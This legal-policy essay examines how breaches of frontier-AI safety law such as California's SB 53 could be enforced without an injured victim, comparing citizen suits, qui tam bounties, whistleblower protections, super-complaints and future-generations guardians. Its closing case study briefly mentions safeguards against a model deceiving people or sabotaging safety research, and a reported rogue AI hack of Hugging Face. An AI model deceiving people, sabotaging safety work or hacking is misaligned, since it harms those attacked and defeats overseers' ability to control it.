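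A regulator would still need evidence for the 1 per cent. In 1900 Missouri sued Illinois because Chicago had begun sending its sewage down a canal towards the Mississippi, from which St Louis drew its water. The US Supreme Court accepted that Missouri could sue, but ruled against it in 1906. Justice Holmes wrote in *Missouri v. Illinois* that such a danger must be "clearly and fully proved", and the experts disagreed about whether typhoid bacteria could survive the journey. Missouri's own towns were also putting sewage into the river. OpenAI could similarly argue that harm from its models is unproven and that the harm has other sources. Developers control most of the tests that might answer the first argument.

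## Proposals for new claimants: citizen suits, bounties and public guardians

A regulator may fail to act on a breach because it lacks staff or evidence, or because its head does not want to fight a powerful company. Several reforms would let someone else act instead, or at least make the regulator explain why it did not.

### Citizen suits

The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets private people and groups sue a company that breaches its pollution permit. They must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the EPA. The suit cannot go ahead if the state or federal government is already diligently pursuing the company in court. If the claimant wins, the court can order the company to stop the breach and can impose penalties, but the penalties go to the US Treasury and the claimant recovers only her legal costs. The breach is often easy to prove because companies must measure their discharges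 and report the results to the government.

The Clean Water Act does not require proof that the pollution damaged anything. But since *Lujan*, a claimant in federal court has had to show a personal injury, whatever the statute says. *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows how modest that injury can be. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded the mercury limit in its permit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the river. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled 7–2 that an environmental group could sue, because some of its members lived nearby and reasonably stayed out of the water for fear of the mercury. It also held that penalties paid to the government helped those members by deterring further violations.

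Congress could pass a similar law for AI and let anyone sue a developer that ignored its own safety framework. Claimants would have trouble showing an injury as specific as the one in *Laidlaw*. Laidlaw discharged mercury into a stretch of river where particular people had wanted to swim, whereas a dangerous model inside a laboratory threatens people everywhere, and few of them change their habits because of it. A hospital that paid for extra network security after the attacks of 2026 might try to sue, but the developer would cite *Clapper* to argue that the expense doesn't count as an injury. In *Clapper*, the Court distinguished *Laidlaw* because nobody disputed that the company was discharging mercury.

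*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a case about missing paperwork, is an even closer parallel. A Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file reports on its hazardous chemicals, and filed them all after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing, because penalties for past breaches would go to the Treasury and do nothing for the group. An AI developer could likewise use the notice period to publish a required document that it had failed to publish. If it had ignored its framework, it might change the framework, which SB 53 lets a large developer do as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

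### Bounties for private enforcers

Citizen suits by people who have not been injured fail partly because the claimant gains nothing from the penalty. Under a *qui tam* law, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the proceeds. The main American example is the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War and covers fraud against the federal government. The person who sues, called a relator, files the complaint in secret while the Justice Department investigates. The department can take over the case, leave it to the relator or ask the court to dismiss it. The defendant may owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and a successful relator usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds.

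In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former lawyer for a state agency alleged that it had overstated its employees' hours to obtain federal grants. He had lost nothing himself. The Supreme Court held that the prospect of a bounty did not give him standing, any more than a bet on the outcome would have. But the government had been injured, and the Act had assigned part of the government's claim to him. (He lost anyway, because the Act did not let relators sue states.)

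The False Claims Act already allows lawsuits over some risks that have not hurt anyone. In 2022 the rocket manufacturer Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a claim by a former employee, Brian Markus, that it had misled federal agencies about its compliance with cybersecurity rules. Markus, who received $2.61 million, did not have to show that the company's security weaknesses had injured anybody. A frontier developer that sells models to the Defense Department could face a similar claim if it lied about following its safety framework and the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Act would not apply to a developer that sold the government nothing.

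A new bounty law for AI safety would have to assign a different kind of claim from the one in a fraud case, where the government has lost money. When a developer breaks a safety rule and no accident follows, the government's only injury is that the developer disobeyed its law. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress can assign that injury to a private person.

A federal appeals court accepted such an assignment in *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010). A patent lawyer had noticed that the company's bow ties still carried the numbers of patents that had expired in the 1950s, and an old statute offered half the fine to anyone who sued over false patent markings. Hundreds of similar suits followed a ruling that courts could count each mislabelled article as a separate offence. In 2011 Congress abolished the bounty, so that only the government could sue for penalties and competitors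 had to show injury to sue for damages.

The False Claims Act now faces a constitutional challenge. In 2024, a Florida judge ruled in a doctor's case about Medicare payments that relators act as improperly appointed federal officers. Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* notes that no court had ruled this way before, and that she drew on doubts expressed by three Supreme Court justices. On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit set her decision aside in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, reasoning that relators are not officers because they do not hold a continuing position. Four other appeals courts agree with that conclusion, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

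The Eleventh Circuit left a broader objection undecided. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the Florida judge must now consider the clauses of the Constitution that give the president executive power and require him to ensure the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants argue that a private person who decides whom to sue in the government's name uses that power without answering to the president. Similar challenges are before the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. If the argument succeeds, Congress could not create a *qui tam* law for AI either.

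Congress could avoid this objection by paying for information instead of lawsuits. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays the informant between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects, but the Commission decides whether to bring a case. Copying this for SB 53 would require larger penalties. Thirty per cent of the Act's maximum penalty is $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk her career and her shares in the company.

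### State laws that need no injury

The federal constitutional limits on standing and executive power do not bind state courts, so a state can let people sue without an injury. California has done this since voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone acting in the public interest can sue a business that gives no warning, after giving the business and public prosecutors 60 days' notice. The claimant doesn't have to show that she fell ill or even bought the product. She can obtain an injunction and keep a quarter of the penalties, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation.

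Private suits under Proposition 65 have led manufacturers to remove lead from tableware and calcium supplements. They have also produced many settlements in which most of the money went to lawyers, and warning signs so common that people ignore them. A version for frontier AI would probably produce fewer trivial cases, because it would apply to a handful of companies rather than to large numbers of shops. It would also allow people to sue without any victim.

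Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. But according to its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Act does not limit remedies under existing law. A non-profit could therefore argue that a developer's breach of SB 53 is an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and ask for an injunction instead of a penalty. It would still have to show that it lost money, as the four groups suing the AI companies in San Francisco must. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the Attorney General.

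### Employees who report a danger

An employee who loses her job for reporting a danger is an identifiable claimant even if the danger has not hurt anyone else. She has lost her wages, her employer caused the loss, and a court can order the employer to pay her or take her back. To win, she has to explain what she reported, and she can demand relevant documents from the company. Her case may reveal a risk that nobody outside the company could have sued over.

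SB 53 relies heavily on such people. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on tips, press reports and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, which now includes a developer's failure to follow its own framework. SB 53 adds protection for employees who report a danger that may be legal. The report must concern a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. She can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superior or a colleague with the power to investigate.

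Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, has this additional protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only members of a safety team. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualified.

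The Act's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. A covered employee who expects an accident to kill 30 people would not be reporting such a risk, because the Act's threshold is higher. LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law protects someone who reports a substantial danger to even one person. An attack a human directs a model to carry out would also fall outside the Act's definition unless it involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

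The Act helps employees more once a dispute reaches court. The employee only has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order protecting her while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

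Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly and show the reports every quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. But if few people qualify to use the channel, the company may be able to guess who wrote a report.

Even a successful retaliation case does not stop the danger, because the court decides whether the company punished the employee unlawfully, not whether the model is safe. The court can reinstate her, but the Attorney General may have no clear authority to intervene if the danger she reported breaks no law. The public may not hear about it, because the Act exempts whistleblower reports from California's public records law and does not expressly protect an employee who speaks to a journalist. Companies can also settle such cases before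 much evidence becomes public.

### Complaints that a regulator must answer

In Britain, the Enterprise Act 2002 lets consumer bodies designated by the government make a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority. They must argue that some feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. The authority must publish a response within 90 days, explaining what it will do, if anything, and why. A consumer body can complain about a whole industry and need not have lost anything itself. It pays for its own research and receives no money even if the complaint succeeds.

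Super-complaints have sometimes achieved a great deal. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which banks sold alongside loans to many people who did not need it or could not claim on it. The regulators investigated and eventually banned banks from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. Customers later recovered about £38 billion, but through separate complaints and rules on mis-selling. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar procedure, which lets approved bodies complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about a material risk of significant harm to users or other members of the public.

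The Online Safety Act is a better model for AI than the Enterprise Act because it uses the words "material risk". But its super-complaint procedure covers online services such as social media, search engines and some chatbots, not an AI model that a company is only testing. A super-complaint about frontier AI would need a regulator with power over the developer, which Britain does not yet have. In the EU, a super-complaint procedure could improve on Article 85 of the AI Act, which sets no deadline for answering a complainant. Complainants can also challenge a regulator's written reasons in court more easily than its failure to respond.

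### Guardians for people not yet born

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a public commissioner to act as guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner can review how a public body considers the long-term effects of its decisions, and can make recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal. It must also publish its response.

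Wales's Future Generations Commissioner can act without an identifiable victim but has little power over anyone who disagrees. The office cannot fine public bodies or overrule their decisions, and it cannot review private companies. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport. The Welsh government abandoned it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental impact, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered. Stronger offices have not lasted. Israel let its parliamentary commission for future generations lapse in 2006 after a single term, and Hungary absorbed its independent commissioner into the general ombudsman's office in 2012.

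Another option is to let someone sue on behalf of future people. Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter asked 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world about this for *Protecting Future Generations*. They asked whether existing law gave various groups a reasonable basis for standing in at least some cases. The Environmental Law Institute reports the share who said yes:

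| Group | Reasonable legal basis for standing |
|---|---|
| People in the country concerned | 99% |
| People in other countries | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
| Non-human animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

The academics also rated, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects each group and how much it should. For people living more than a century from now, they wanted about three times as much protection as they thought the law provides. Martinez and Winter report in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that 74.5 per cent agreed that the law has feasible and predictable mechanisms for influencing the world at least 100 years ahead, and 40.9 per cent agreed for 1,000 years. While 84 per cent thought such mechanisms existed for climate change, 56 per cent thought so for AI, the lowest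 of the seven areas surveyed.

Harris points out in a summary of the survey that there can be a reasonable basis for a claim and an equally reasonable basis for rejecting it. These answers therefore do not mean that 68 per cent of the academics would expect a lawsuit for people born next century to succeed. About four-fifths of the respondents described themselves as at least somewhat liberal, although Martinez and Winter found similar views among conservatives.

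Harris writes that no court has yet let future generations sue, while the Environmental Law Institute counts a handful of cases. The best known is *Minors Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), in which the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations to come. The children were alive and had rights of their own, so the case did not depend on the claims of the unborn. *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler, 2021) reports that 81 of the world's 196 constitutions mentioned future generations by 2021, but a mention alone does not give anyone the right to go to court.

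In the United States, a guardian would avoid the federal standing problem only if it were part of the government, which can enforce its own laws without a victim. A private guardian appointed by Congress for people born in 2100 would still have to show that those people face an imminent injury. A government guardian would act much like an attorney general, but with a longer time horizon and probably a smaller budget.

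### The dispute over private enforcement

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025) argues that private parties should not be able to enforce AI rules unless they have suffered harm. It proposes that injured people be able to sue under existing law, and that only public officials enforce any new rules on AI. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, published the paper. Both authors work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies in this kind of case.

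Their first objection is that people who have not been hurt will sue over trivial breaches. They cite a woman who filed more than 600 suits in five years over hotel websites that gave too little information about disabled access, although she did not plan to stay at the hotels. They also worry that settlements of such cases could bind people who later turn out to have been injured. This worry is serious for AI, because if a class of everyone exposed to a dangerous model settled for a few dollars each, the developer might argue after a disaster that the victims had already given up their claims.

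Goldberg and Hansen also argue that lawyers choose cases based on fees, not the public interest. Their main example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people claim at least $1,000 if a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without the required notice and consent. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that claimants need not show any further harm. Goldberg and Hansen report that the number of cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The fast-food chain White Castle faced a potential bill of $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees. Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found average payments of $506 to plaintiffs and $11.5 million to their lawyers.

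That last comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it sets one person's payment against the lawyers' total. In a class of 50,000, payments of $506 come to $25.3 million, more than twice the lawyers' share. The $17 billion figure resulted from counting every scan as a new violation. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once. At $1,000 a person, that would reduce White Castle's bill to $9.5 million, about what the company settled for. A legislature can therefore prevent much of the abuse by limiting damages, without removing the right to sue.

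The American Civil Liberties Union also used the Illinois law to sue Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs on the internet. In 2022 the company agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States, a result that public enforcers had not achieved. Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, and he brought no case until 2022. He then obtained $1.4 billion from Meta, more than twice the $650 million that a private class had won from the company in Illinois. The comparison suggests that private claimants act sooner, though a determined attorney general can win more money.

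The third objection is that enforcing a law takes judgement. An official can warn a company that made an honest mistake, fine one that acted in bad faith and clarify the rules for everyone else. Goldberg and Hansen note that 75 per cent of companies corrected the problem after California's Attorney General notified them of breaches of the state's privacy law. A private lawyer has less reason to accept a correction, because a company that quickly corrects a breach may owe no fee.

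Citizen suits and *qui tam* laws partly meet this objection by giving the government the first chance to act. But officials can misuse that chance. In *Laidlaw*, the company asked the state to sue it so that the environmental group could not. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge let the group's suit continue because he did not consider this diligent enforcement.

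California's officials have pursued OpenAI more actively. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a formal investigation, begun in August, of the attack on Hugging Face and a subpoena in late September. The state sued in November. Private claimants would have added little to that case, but they might matter under an attorney general with other priorities.

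Goldberg and Hansen's proposal would also restrict public enforcement. They say the use of AI should lead to financial penalties only if someone used it maliciously and caused "specific, identifiable harm". Under that rule, neither a private claimant nor the Attorney General could obtain a penalty for a near miss.

A better argument against private suits applies specifically to safety frameworks. Developers choose most of their own commitments, so if anyone could sue over a broken promise, company lawyers would have a strong reason to make the promises vague. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements itself, or by letting private claimants seek only an order to comply, not money.

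### One broken promise

A dispute from February 2026 shows how these routes would work in practice. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that the framework required for such a model. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company's tests suggested it could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

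Suppose that another developer clearly breaks its framework in this way and nobody is hurt.

| Route | Who could act | What they must show besides the breach | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | California's Attorney General | Nothing | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal citizen suit, under a new law | Anyone the law names | A personal injury that the court can remedy | Dismissal |
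| False Claims Act | An insider with evidence | A lie that mattered to a federal payment | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties |
| Federal AI bounty, under a new law | An insider or watchdog | Nothing, if Congress may assign the claim | A share of the penalty, after years of constitutional argument |
| State right of action, under a new law | Any resident or organisation | Nothing, if the statute says so | An order to apply the safeguards |
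| Retaliation claim | An employee punished for reporting the breach | That her report contributed to the punishment | Her job back or compensation, and perhaps publicity |
| Super-complaint, under a new law | An approved organisation | A material risk of significant harm | A reply with reasons |
| Future generations commissioner with powers over companies | The commissioner | Nothing | A recommendation |

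The Midas Project could not use most of these routes today. It found the alleged breach by comparing OpenAI's published framework with its safety report on the model. That method works only when a company's documents contradict each other. If OpenAI had reported applying the safeguards when it had not, only an employee or an inspector could have discovered the breach.

A private right to enforce SB 53's reporting duty would not have helped after the attack on Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

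A state court could order the developer in the example to install the missing safeguards. The developer could then rewrite its framework so that it no longer required them, and ask the judge to lift the order. The judge might have to agree unless the legislature had made those safeguards compulsory.
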